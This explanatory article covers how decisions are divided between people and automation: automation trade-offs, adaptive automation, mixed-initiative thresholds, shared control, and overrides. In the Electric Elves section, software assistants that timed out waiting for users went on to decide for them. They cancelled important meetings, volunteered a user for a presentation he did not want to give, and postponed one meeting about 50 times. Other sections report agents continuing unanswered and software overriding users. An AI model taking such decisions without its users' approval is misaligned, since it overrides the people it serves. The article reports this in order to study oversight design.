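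The calculation assumes that a failure does the same harm however rare failures are. If Bainbridge is right, each failure does more harm when failures are rarer, because people get less practice and pay less attention. Making the software twice as reliable could therefore help less than expected.

### Does the trade-off appear in a nuclear control room?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that these laboratory results applied to complex work. Their talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), whose subtitle refers to a "road to disillusionment", lists simulator projects from 1997 onwards on topics such as trust in automation, types of automation and automated procedures.

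Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators performing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Crews used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system, working manually and with three degrees of automation, and at some point a valve failed to close. More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at handling the failure, and their measured situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

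Wickens and colleagues replied that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation breaks down or gives bad advice, whereas here the valve broke and the procedure system kept working. Good automated support might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but that would not show how the crew would cope if it lost that support.

This objection is serious, but the result is still relevant to plant managers, who want to know whether automated procedures make crews worse at handling faults in the plant itself. The study gives some evidence that they do not. It does not show what would happen if the procedure system gave the crew an instruction to open the wrong valve.

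Their other objections concern the measurements. The situation awareness test measured whether operators knew which plant parameters were important, but someone recovering from a failure needs to know the parameters' current values. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether better performance in normal operation offset any loss crews might suffer in a failure. With eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real difference. The operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the trend that the lumberjack model predicts, although Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to performance.

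Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, because few existed at the time. They also acknowledge that one of their 18 experiments, by Calhoun, Draper and Ruff on routing unmanned aircraft, conflicts with the effect. They regard whether the effect applies to complex work as an open question.

*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, adds some evidence from a complex control environment. Operators reported less workload as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted periods, and performance varied least between operators when automation was at its highest level. A middle level also brought much of the benefit, potentially at lower cost. But disruption to the work is different from a failure of the automation, so the objection about the broken valve applies to these results too.

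Kaber came to question the levels-of-automation models he had helped develop. Responding to him, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that people's behaviour in complex systems may depend on more than the stages of information processing the models are based on. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying some parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others could address some of Kaber's concerns about using it in design.

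Part of the disagreement is about what "automation failure" means. In the students' game, automation switched off and the person took over. In an aircraft, the automation may keep working as designed in a situation its designers did not foresee, or one part may fail while others compensate. For this reason, Skraaning and Jamieson examined several airline accidents in 2024 and found failures more complex than those in most experiments.

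Findings on cars are also mixed. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies found that partial automation led to a less suitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

A test that answered both sides would give professional crews realistic tasks, measure their routine performance, and then make the support system fail, sometimes by stopping and sometimes by giving plausible but wrong advice. It would need enough crews to detect a moderate difference, which is expensive when the crews are nuclear operators and each session occupies a full simulator.

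## Since the 1970s: changing the division of decisions during operation

In most of the experiments on automation failure, researchers kept the level of automation fixed for a whole trial. Workload varies more in real work. A pilot may have little to do during an hour of cruising and too much during ten minutes of landing, so a fixed division of tasks will suit one phase better than the other. In the 1970s William Rouse, an engineer at the University of Illinois, proposed that the division should change with the situation.

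*Human interaction with an intelligent computer in multi-task situations* (Rouse, 1975) used a simulation of detecting and correcting failures to examine fixed and changing allocation between a person and a computer. *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (Rouse, Chu and colleagues, 1976) reported that such simulations had shown that a pilot and computer could perform better together if the computer adapted to the current state of the aircraft, the pilot and itself.

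### A queue with two servers

Rouse and colleagues treated the cockpit as a queue in which tasks arrive at random and either the pilot or the computer can deal with them. Both make mistakes, and neither has complete information about what the other is doing. They may get in each other's way if they attend to the same fault, and the fault goes unhandled if each leaves it to the other.

The team built a simulated cockpit to study this. The pilot flew along a route on a map while watching a row of dials. When a needle pointed downwards, the pilot typed in the number of the faulty subsystem and worked through a checklist to repair it. The researchers could raise the workload by making faults more frequent. They planned to measure pilots working alone, then add a computer that followed a fixed policy. They also planned to test whether pilots noticed when the computer's performance got worse.

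In *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, Chu and Rouse (1979) proposed using the computer as a backup. It would take over responsibility when the person's workload became excessive and give it back when the workload was acceptable again.

A single threshold could make the computer switch on and off repeatedly. Rouse and colleagues reviewed queueing research that has a solution for cases where switching carries a penalty. The server starts when more than *M* customers are waiting and stops only when the number falls to a lower limit, *m*. With *M* = 4 and *m* = 1, the computer would join in when a fifth task arrived and continue until one was left. In a cockpit, part of the penalty is the attention a pilot needs to notice that the computer has taken over a task or handed it back.

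### What should trigger a change

This approach became known as adaptive automation, in which the system itself changes the division of tasks during operation. Outside a simulation, tasks do not always form a queue that a computer can count, so designers have considered four other kinds of sign that the person needs help.

The simplest trigger for shifting a task to software is a critical event. For example, software might take over fuel management whenever the aircraft begins its final approach. Pilots can learn a rule like this, but it applies whether or not the pilot is coping well. A trigger based on measured performance takes this into account. The software could take over a task when a pilot misses two warnings in a minute, for example, though it would step in only after the pilot had missed them.

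Physiological signs of workload, such as changes in heart rate, pupil size or brain activity, may appear before a mistake does. They are also available when a pilot is only watching and has no performance to measure. But they are hard to interpret, since a fast heartbeat can come from fear or physical effort as well as mental work. The remaining option is a model of the operator, which predicts workload from the current tasks and the time a typical person needs for each. Chu and Rouse's threshold depends on such a model. This kind of model can trigger help in advance, but the person at the controls may not be typical. Designers can also combine triggers, for example by checking a model's prediction against the person's performance.

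Too little work can also trigger a change in automation. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* warns that underload can be as disastrous as overload. An adaptive system might therefore give a bored operator something to do. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues had similarly wanted to keep controllers active. The naval paper cites seven studies in which adaptive automation brought benefits such as better performance, lower workload or preserved skills, but it describes the timing of the changes as a continuing challenge.

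One early experiment tested how people perform after a computer returns a task to them. On a PC-based flight simulator, 24 people who were not pilots did tracking, monitoring and fuel management tasks, any of which the computer could take over. Short periods of automation improved performance, and the researchers found no evidence that it got worse after the return to manual control. This result differs from the poor recoveries in the failure experiments, perhaps because the periods were short and the automation had not broken down. The subjects also had no professional skills to lose.

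The benefit depends on which part of the work switches between person and computer. *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) combined the pair's earlier levels of automation with allocation that changed over time. People had better situation awareness when the computer took turns assisting with decisions than when it took turns at monitoring or implementation. An earlier experiment by Kaber and Endsley with students had similar results.

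### Delegating with a playbook

With all these triggers, the computer decides when the division changes. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, Clamann (2003) lists the choices that designers have to make, including who or what has the authority to start the automation. In adaptable automation, the person has that authority.

In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argued for adaptable systems that let supervisors delegate to machines much as managers delegate to people. A manager can give a trusted employee only a goal or specify every step, and can change the amount of detail from one job to the next. Miller and Parasuraman argued that delegating to machines in this way could lead to better situation awareness, a more balanced workload and better overall performance.

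For this to work, the supervisor and the machines need a shared model of the tasks, arranged as a hierarchy. Miller and Parasuraman compared this model to a sports team's playbook. When a captain calls a play by name, each player knows what to do because the team has already agreed what the name means. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) had earlier applied the idea to one or a few people controlling many vehicles.

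A supervisor with four uncrewed aircraft might call a play named "watch the bridge". The play consists of flying to the bridge, taking up positions, keeping a camera on it and replacing any aircraft that runs low on fuel. Each of these steps is made up of smaller tasks. A supervisor in a hurry can give only the play's name and let the software fill in the rest. With more time, the supervisor can choose the route, forbid flight over a nearby village, or reserve one aircraft for another job.

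The aircraft then have no single level of automation, because the supervisor may have chosen the route but let the software control the camera. Miller and Parasuraman therefore redefined a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorisations for particular tasks. This definition addresses one of the problems with applying the 1978 scale to whole systems.

*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports three experiments with a simple playbook. People supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They could call plays, steer the robots from point to point by hand, or do both. The results gave initial support to flexible delegation. The test was favourable, though, because a supervisor can easily remember what a handful of plays do. Finding the right play among a hundred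 would take more effort.

The effort of delegating is the main argument for adaptive automation. A person who is too busy to do a task may also be too busy to delegate it, and may not realise they need help. An adaptive system can step in without waiting for a request. The argument for adaptable automation is that it is more predictable, because people are less likely to be surprised by a change they made themselves. An adaptive system could take over a task just as a pilot was about to perform it, leaving the pilot to work out what had happened.

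Neither approach is best in every case. A person with only seconds to react may not have time to call a play. When work comes in predictable phases, people can delegate before they become busy. Users of AI coding agents also change the division themselves, but they do so over weeks, as they come to trust the agents with more. Some machines avoid an all-or-nothing handover by blending the person's commands with their own.

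### When to act and when to ask

A system that can change the division of decisions needs a rule for when to act on its own. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes one based on probability. Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research had built LookOut, a program that read incoming e-mail and helped with appointments. LookOut used the words in a message to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Its developers initially trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

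Suppose the user wants the action with probability *p*. If the software acts, it gains *g* when the user wanted the action and loses *l* when the user did not. Doing nothing counts as zero. The expected value of acting is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*

and this is greater than zero when

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If a right action gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9, the software should act only if it is more than 90% confident. At exactly 90%, ten actions would on average include nine right ones, which gain 9 in total, and one wrong one, which loses 9, so the gains and losses cancel.

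Horvitz's own version is more general because it also gives a value to each outcome of doing nothing. If doing nothing when the user wanted help has a value of −2, the threshold falls to 9/12, or 75%. Horvitz gives the example of a user in a hurry, for whom a missed opportunity is worse. When the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted action does more harm, so the threshold rises.

The 90% threshold compares acting with doing nothing, but the software can also ask the user first. Suppose that interrupting the user is a loss of *c*, that the user always answers correctly, and that the software acts only if the answer is yes. Asking is then worth *p* − *c*, and acting without asking, with the same gain of 1 and loss of 9, is worth 10*p* − 9. Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above *c*, and acting without asking is better than asking when *p* is above 1 − *c*/9.

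| Cost of a question | Do nothing | Ask | Act without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 10% | 10% to 98.9% | Above 98.9% |
| 0.45 | Below 45% | 45% to 95% | Above 95% |
| 0.9 or more | Below 90% | Never | Above 90% |

At 95% confidence, acting is worth 0.5 on average, while asking first is worth 0.85 after subtracting a penalty of 0.1 for the question. When the penalty for asking is small, software should therefore be much more confident than 90% before it acts alone. The original 90% threshold applies only when the penalty is so large that asking is never the best choice.

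The rule also requires accurate probabilities. If software acts whenever it reports 95% confidence but is right only 85% of the time, it loses an average of 0.5 per action, even though it follows the rule. Someone has to set the gains and losses too. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

Horvitz describes how LookOut worked but doesn't report whether its users made fewer mistakes or saved time. Even so, Mutlu, a professor who teaches interaction design, still presents the framework in lecture slides from 2026 as "the foundational framework for proactive intelligent systems".

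The calculation of whether to ask a question assumes that the user will answer. When LookOut's users ignored a question, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. An unanswered question did little harm there because only one person was involved, but it does more harm when other people are waiting for the decision.

### Handing over a decision and taking it back

Electric Elves was a system of software assistants that researchers at the University of Southern California used in their own office. Each user had an assistant named Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer the user to give a presentation. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), describe how the first version learned from users' past choices when to decide for itself and when to ask. If it asked and the user did not reply, it waited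 indefinitely, which could leave colleagues waiting in the meeting room.

The researchers added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday made the decision. The result was a series of failures:

- Milind Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- David Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after he failed to answer in time.
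- Another Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

Waiting for the user had wasted the team's time, and when the time limit expired, important decisions went to software that was not good enough to make them. Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers that can also include changes to the team's arrangements. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for giving it to the agent, and D for a change such as postponing the meeting. H(5)A means "ask the user, wait five minutes, then let the agent decide". HDHA means "ask, postpone the meeting, ask again, then let the agent decide".

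The value of a decision at time *t* is its expected quality minus the cost of having waited until then, *W*(*t*). If *P*(*t*) describes how likely the user is to answer at each moment, and the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions stays constant at *Q*<sub>H</sub> and *Q*<sub>A</sub>, the expected value of asking and then taking the decision back at time *T* is

∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) [*Q*<sub>H</sub> − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + (probability of no answer by *T*) × [*Q*<sub>A</sub> − *W*(*T*)].

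The first part covers cases where the user answers in time, and the second covers cases where the agent has to decide.

A simpler version with five-minute steps shows whether Friday should keep waiting. Suppose the user's decision is worth 10, Friday's is worth 4, and the user has a 50% chance of replying in any five-minute period. Waiting one more period improves the decision by an average of 3, half the difference between the two values. If each period of delay loses the team 2, Friday should wait. The same calculation applies after every period, so Friday should never take the decision back.

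But if the penalty for waiting doubles each period, from 2 to 4 to 8, as more people gather in the room, Friday should wait one period and then decide. Postponing the meeting can make it worthwhile to wait a second period. If postponing carries a penalty of 0.5 and reduces the second period's penalty from 4 to 2, waiting again has a net benefit of 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Scerri and colleagues estimated these quantities for their own office. Users took about five minutes to answer a question on their office computer, but about an hour to answer one on a handheld device. The researchers then calculated the value of several strategies, in arbitrary units:

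| Meeting and user's location | Friday decides at once | Ask, then Friday decides | Ask, postpone, then Friday decides |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

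The user was an active participant in the small meeting and a passive one in the large meeting. Waiting indefinitely was far worse in every case, with a value of −277 in the first row and below −60 million in the second. Asking helps a lot when the user is nearby, but in the last row it has no higher value than letting Friday decide at once. No strategy is best in every row, which helps explain why one fixed time limit failed.

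In the new version, Friday used a Markov decision process, a method for planning a series of actions when their outcomes are uncertain. The model for each meeting had 2,800 possible states, based on factors including the time, the user's location and how often Friday had already postponed the meeting. A fourth postponement carried an infinite penalty. Users could add rules, such as a ban on moving meetings to lunchtime or on acting without permission in the last five minutes. These rules gave the adaptive system an adaptable part, which let users account for information the model lacked.

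Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. It monitored nearly 700 meetings, and for most users about half of these were delayed or cancelled. Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own. None of the four kinds of failure happened again. This is good evidence that the new method worked in that office, but the users were members of the research group, and there was no comparison group using a simpler method. Some people also began arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

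In some conditions, Friday asked for help most often when the stakes were moderate. As Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for postponing a meeting in their model, Friday's policy first included more questions and then fewer. When the penalty is small, Friday can decide alone because a mistake does little harm. It can also decide alone when the penalty is very large, because it can confidently rule out postponing. A system that asks questions often is therefore not necessarily handling the most serious decisions.

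Software for AI agents still uses time-outs. In 2025, Cihon and colleagues described an automatic reply in AutoGen that lets an agent continue if nobody answers. This has the same form as H(5)A. A single delay may suit a web search, where a mistake does little harm, but it is a poor rule for deleting files that nobody can restore.

### Losing track of who has control

Each handover can also cause misunderstanding. A mode is a setting that determines how a machine behaves and responds to commands, so the same action can have different effects in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when a person does not know who makes a decision, or how the machine will handle it.

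Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*, studied the problem in airliners with flight management systems, which can fly a programmed route from take-off to landing. These systems give pilots at least five ways to change altitude. They can also change mode without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or comes close to an unsafe condition. Pilots therefore have to remember their own commands and anticipate what the system will do by itself.

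Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated mission that included an aborted take-off. Thirteen did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling thrust, so they did not disconnect it to get full manual control. Another three could explain the settings afterwards but had not used that knowledge at the time. Only four responded completely correctly, and one of them said he was just trying to follow standard procedure.

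Sarter and Woods also discuss a fatal crash at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower target altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous one. At that point, the selection also activated "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the system maintains speed by descending steeply. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

The accident shows that adaptable automation is not always predictable. The pilot changed the mode himself, but the effect of his action depended on a condition he had probably not noticed. A playbook could have the same weakness if the effect of a play depended on where the aircraft were when the supervisor called it.

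Displays can make the active mode easier to recognise by showing each mode's values in a different format. In one airliner, pilots entered both the rate and the angle of descent in the same window, where 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. As a remedy of their own, the more experienced pilots often chose simpler modes during busy phases of the simulated flight. These modes held a single target and generally changed only when the pilot gave a new command. Pilots who had just finished training on the aircraft tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the situation.

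## Since the 1990s: sharing one control, and the power to override

In traded control, a person and a machine take turns having full control, which creates a particular risk of losing track of which one has it. A car that parks itself while the driver waits uses traded control. In shared control, the person and the machine act on the same control at the same time, as when a steering wheel pushes gently towards the middle of the lane while the driver steers.

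Researchers differ on where to draw the line between shared and traded control. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats all switching between person and machine as a kind of shared control, and uses "traded control" for cases where a robot takes over a whole sub-task. Much of this research concerns remotely operated robot arms. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) cites an early example from 1963, when Goertz proposed arms that could handle radioactive material and turn a crank even if the operator's movements were imprecise.

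### Mixing two commands

Suppose a person is guiding a robot arm towards a bottle on a crowded table. Dragan and Srinivasa described policy blending, a general way for software to help. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and blending mixes the person's action with the one the software would choose.

The software first predicts the person's goal by comparing how much of a detour the robot hand's path would be for each object. Suppose the hand has travelled 50 cm and is now 40 cm from a cup and 55 cm from the bottle. The direct distances from its starting point were 60 cm to the cup and 100 cm to the bottle. Reaching the cup would take 90 cm in total, a detour of 30 cm, while reaching the bottle would take 105 cm, a detour of only 5 cm. The bottle is the likelier goal, although the cup is closer.

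In Dragan and Srinivasa's model, the probability of a goal falls exponentially with the length of the detour a person would have made to reach it. If each 10 cm of detour counts as one unit and both objects were equally likely at the start, a 30 cm detour gives the cup a weight of *e*<sup>−3</sup> and a 5 cm detour gives the bottle a weight of *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, so the bottle's probability is about 92%. In their experiment, a prediction that used the starting point was right for significantly more of each movement than one based on the nearest object. But it can fail if people take inefficient paths, as some users did by moving the arm one joint at a time.

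Next, the software calculates how it would move the arm towards the predicted goal. Finally, it mixes the two commands:

*u* = (1 − *a*) *u*<sub>human</sub> + *a* *u*<sub>robot</sub>

When *a* is 0, the person has full control, and when *a* is 1, the software does. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that *a* should depend on how confident the software is in its prediction. One of their measures of confidence is 1 − *d*/*D*, where *d* is the distance to the predicted goal and *D* is the distance beyond which confidence is zero.

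Suppose the hand is 20 cm from the bottle, *D* is 50 cm, and *a* equals the confidence, which is 0.6. The person pushes straight ahead at 10 cm per second, while the software would move the arm 8 cm per second ahead and 6 to the left. The arm moves 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8 cm per second ahead and 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 to the left. At a distance of 5 cm, *a* is 0.9 and the leftward speed rises to 5.4 cm per second, so the arm can reach the bottle even if the person's aim is poor.

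*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) limits *a* to 0.8 so that the person always has some control, but this may not be enough to stop the arm. If the software commands 10 cm per second forward and the person commands the same speed backward, the arm still moves forward at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 cm per second. The person can move the arm backward only if the software treats the resistance as evidence that its prediction is wrong and lowers *a* below 0.5.

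Dragan and Srinivasa tested two versions with eight students, who controlled a robot arm by moving their own. In the "timid" version, the software's share rose with its confidence but never reached full control. In the "aggressive" version, the software took full control once its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers deliberately made the prediction wrong in half the tasks.

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and the aggressive version took 19.4 seconds longer than the timid one. That difference depends heavily on how often the software was wrong. On hard tasks with a correct prediction, the aggressive version was faster for every user. The researchers estimated it would be more efficient overall if the software were wrong less than 16% of the time. Users generally preferred the faster version, but on easy tasks some chose the timid one because they felt more in control. Others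 followed the aggressive version's movements without realising they were not controlling the arm.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that the division of control should depend on the software's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

### Two safe paths into an obstacle

Blending can cause an accident even when the person and the software both make good decisions. Suppose a powered wheelchair is approaching a pillar one metre wide. The person steers to pass one metre to the left of its centre, and the software plans to pass one metre to the right. If we ignore the wheelchair's width, both paths miss the pillar by half a metre. If *a* is the software's share of control, the blended path passes 2*a* − 1 metres to the right of the centre. With equal shares, this is zero, so the wheelchair hits the middle of the pillar.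 It hits the pillar whenever *a* is between 0.25 and 0.75.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, used a similar example to criticise this kind of averaging, which is common in assistive wheelchairs. Low and high values of *a* both avoid the pillar, but a low value gives the person little help and a high value overrules a person who had already chosen a safe path. Trautman proved that if either side has more than one plausible path, averaging is not the best method, judged by safety, efficiency and agreement with the person.

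His alternative considers several safe paths and favours those close to the person's. Suppose the software gives the right-hand path a weight of 0.6 and the left-hand path 0.4. In a simplified version of Trautman's formula, the software multiplies each weight by *e*<sup>−*x*²/2</sup>, where *x* is the distance in metres from the person's path. The right-hand path is two metres away, so its weight falls to about 0.08. The left-hand path matches the person's, so it keeps its weight of 0.4 and the wheelchair goes left. Trautman's argument is mathematical, and he did no experiments.

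Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, except in contrived cases, when the user's and the machine's inputs to a blended system cancel out, the user can find a command that gets it moving again, though the movement may not be safe.

### Helping before the goal is clear

With blending, help also tends to come late, because the software waits until it is confident of one goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) proposed a method that acts while the goal is still uncertain. For each possible action, the software estimates how much work would remain to reach each goal, weights these estimates by the goals' probabilities, and chooses the action with the lowest average.

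Suppose a robot arm holds a fork above two pieces of food, and reaching either will take 10 more seconds, including the time to turn the fork downwards. If the arm spends one second turning the fork, 9 seconds of work remain whichever piece the person wants. Spending that second moving left instead leaves 9 seconds if the person wants the left piece and 11 if they want the right one. If both are equally likely, moving left leaves an average of 10 seconds, so the arm turns the fork first. Once it has finished, it moves left as soon as the left piece becomes the more likely goal.

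The software updates the probabilities using only the person's commands. If it also counted its own movements as evidence, moving towards the left piece would raise the probability it assigned to the person wanting that piece. To simplify, the method also assumes that the software will learn the true goal at the next step, so the software never moves just to find out what the person wants.

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) compared the method with blending in two experiments. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics picked up objects with a robot arm. They were faster with the new method and moved the joystick less, but felt less in control. They tended to prefer blending, though not by a statistically significant margin. One user admitted being a little faster with the new method but disliked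 the feeling that the arm had a mind of its own.

The second experiment used a harder task, spearing a chosen piece of food with a fork. The researchers analysed results from 22 people, who used remote operation, blending, the new method and full autonomy. Blending helped for only 31% of the time and took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold. By then, people had often turned the fork themselves, which was the hardest part. Blending was not significantly faster than remote operation.

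People were faster and more successful with the new method than with either blending or remote operation. They also liked it more than blending, even though they again felt less in control. Full autonomy was the fastest, but it chose the piece of food itself, and one user complained that it had ignored the marshmallow they wanted. People tended to rank full autonomy below remote operation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

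These experiments suggest that people will give up some control if the help makes a difficult task much easier. But with the new method, if the camera had slightly misjudged the position of the food, the software kept moving the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to override it.

### Learned assistance

Javdani and colleagues' software needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed both requirements. Their software learns by trial and error how valuable each action is, given what its sensors detect and what the person is doing. It discards actions whose value is too low and carries out whichever remaining action is closest to the person's command.

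Suppose a drone pilot steers hard left. The software estimates a value of 2 for hard left, 7 for slightly left, 9 for straight ahead and 10 for right. With a threshold of 6, it rejects hard left and goes slightly left, even though right has the highest value. Reddy and colleagues wanted the software to stay close to the person's commands because people steer by watching the effects of their actions. If the software regularly ignores their commands, they steer worse.

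In tests with 12 people playing a landing game and four flying a real drone, people did better with the assistance than without it. Reddy and colleagues described the work as a proof of concept. The method still needs a signal of success, so the user may have to report whether each attempt worked.

*Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) compares such methods to components wired in series. The person's command goes into the software, and only the software's output reaches the robot. Blending is more like wiring in parallel, because the person's command and the software's both contribute to the movement. The paper notes that users have reported being less comfortable with the series arrangement, even when it performed better.

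Newer methods add human control to robot policies that already exist. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, combined such a model with joystick commands in three ways, without retraining it. In the first, the person took over completely whenever they moved the joystick. In another, the software mixed the two commands equally. The last method set the model's share according to how far its direction agreed with the person's:

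*a* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−6 cos *θ*</sup>)

Here *θ* is the angle between the two commands. If they point the same way, *a* is 0.998 and the model has almost full control. If they are at right angles, the person and the model each have half the control. If they point in opposite directions, *a* falls to 0.002, so a person can override the model by pushing the joystick the opposite way. In all three methods, the model had full control when the person let go of the joystick.

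Fourteen people tried the methods in simulation, and 13 used a real robot arm. Workload is on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better:

| Who controls the arm | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Equal mixture | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
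| Mixture based on agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |
| Person takes over when active | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |

The equal mixture did not help in simulation, probably because one task required the person to keep moving against the model's commands. Traded control, in which the person takes over completely, had the highest success rate on the real arm. Zhou and colleagues tested each method only against remote operation, so this is not firm evidence that switching is better than blending. They also chose tasks on which the model alone usually failed, and a more reliable model would leave less for the person to correct.

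Other work from 2026 also keeps a role for people. In a demonstration of *Assistron* (2026), the robot worked alone for over half the time, but the user still had to step in, for example to guide a pen right above a cup. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports that a learned assistant made people faster and more successful at three delicate assembly tasks. In one, it held the robot's hand steady above a peg and let the user decide when to grasp. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), the software also uses the blended movements as training data, so a person's corrections affect what the robot does later.

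### Pushing on the same wheel

In haptic shared control, a person and a machine push on the same wheel or stick, so the person can feel which way the machine is pushing. With a joystick that lacks this feedback, people can only infer the software's share of control from the robot's movements.

Suppose a car has a motor attached to its steering wheel. The software sets a target of 10 degrees to the left, and the motor applies 0.2 newton metres of torque for each degree between the wheel's position and that target. A driver who holds the wheel straight feels a pull of 2 newton metres. If the driver relaxes, the wheel turns left. If the driver sees a cyclist on that side, they can keep holding the wheel or push harder against the motor, without pressing a button or waiting for the software to hand over control.

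The motor's stiffness has much the same effect as *a*. With a stiffness of 0.4 newton metres per degree, the driver has to resist twice the torque. Designers can also limit the motor's torque so that a driver can always overpower it, but the limit has to be low enough for the weakest driver. A very weak motor would be easy to override but would not help much.

Surgical robots use a related method called virtual fixtures, which Rosenberg described in 1993. The software guides the surgeon's tool along a set path, much as a ruler guides a pencil. The guidance can be rigid or give way under pressure.

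In 2005, Griffiths and Gillespie tested a motorised steering wheel with 11 people in a driving simulator. The wheel's assistance improved lane-keeping by at least 30% and reduced the need to look at the road by 29%. Drivers kept their hands on the wheel throughout, which may reduce the loss of involvement that Endsley and Kiris found under full automation. But a driver who looks at the road less may be slower to see something the software has missed.

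### What an override needs

An override cancels or replaces the other party's decision. Resisting a motorised wheel is one of the simplest kinds. Most systems need a more explicit one:

| Form | What it does | What it particularly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Cancels an action before it starts | A warning and time to object |
| Interruption | Halts an action already under way | An action that can stop halfway without causing harm |
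| Takeover | Replaces the machine's commands with the person's | Understanding of the situation and the skill to handle it |
| Emergency stop | Ends all movement or cuts the power | A state in which stopping is safe |

All four require a person to notice the problem, understand what to do, and have enough time and the authority to do it. The machine also needs a safe state to end up in. A factory robot can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft has to keep flying.

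Reaction time limits an override even without the delay of an undersea link. If a robot arm moves at half a metre per second and a person takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button, the arm travels 75 cm before it begins to brake, so the button cannot protect anything closer than that. A person who is able to intervene may also not be paying attention, as in the fatal crash of a test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

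Authority can depend on workplace rules as well as engineering. An operator may have a working stop button but need a manager's permission to halt production. If the manager takes ten minutes to answer, the operator cannot use the button in an emergency without breaking the rules.

### Two aircraft that override their pilots

Machines can also override people. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) describes "minimum intervention" control, in which software replaces a person's command only if that command would lead to an unsafe state. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began to introduce on the F-16 fighter in 2014, follows a similar principle.

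The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If that path leads into the ground, the system waits until almost the last moment when the aircraft can still recover, then rolls it upright, pulls up sharply and returns control to the pilot. In 2016, the system saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness during a training flight over Arizona.

Because the system acts so late, it rarely interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. Its designers ranked avoiding the ground below doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. The pilot can also cancel the recovery. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which Mica Endsley introduced as the service's chief scientist, allows for automatic takeover in limited cases, such as when there is very little time or people are about to die. Otherwise, it recommends that pilots choose when to use autonomy.

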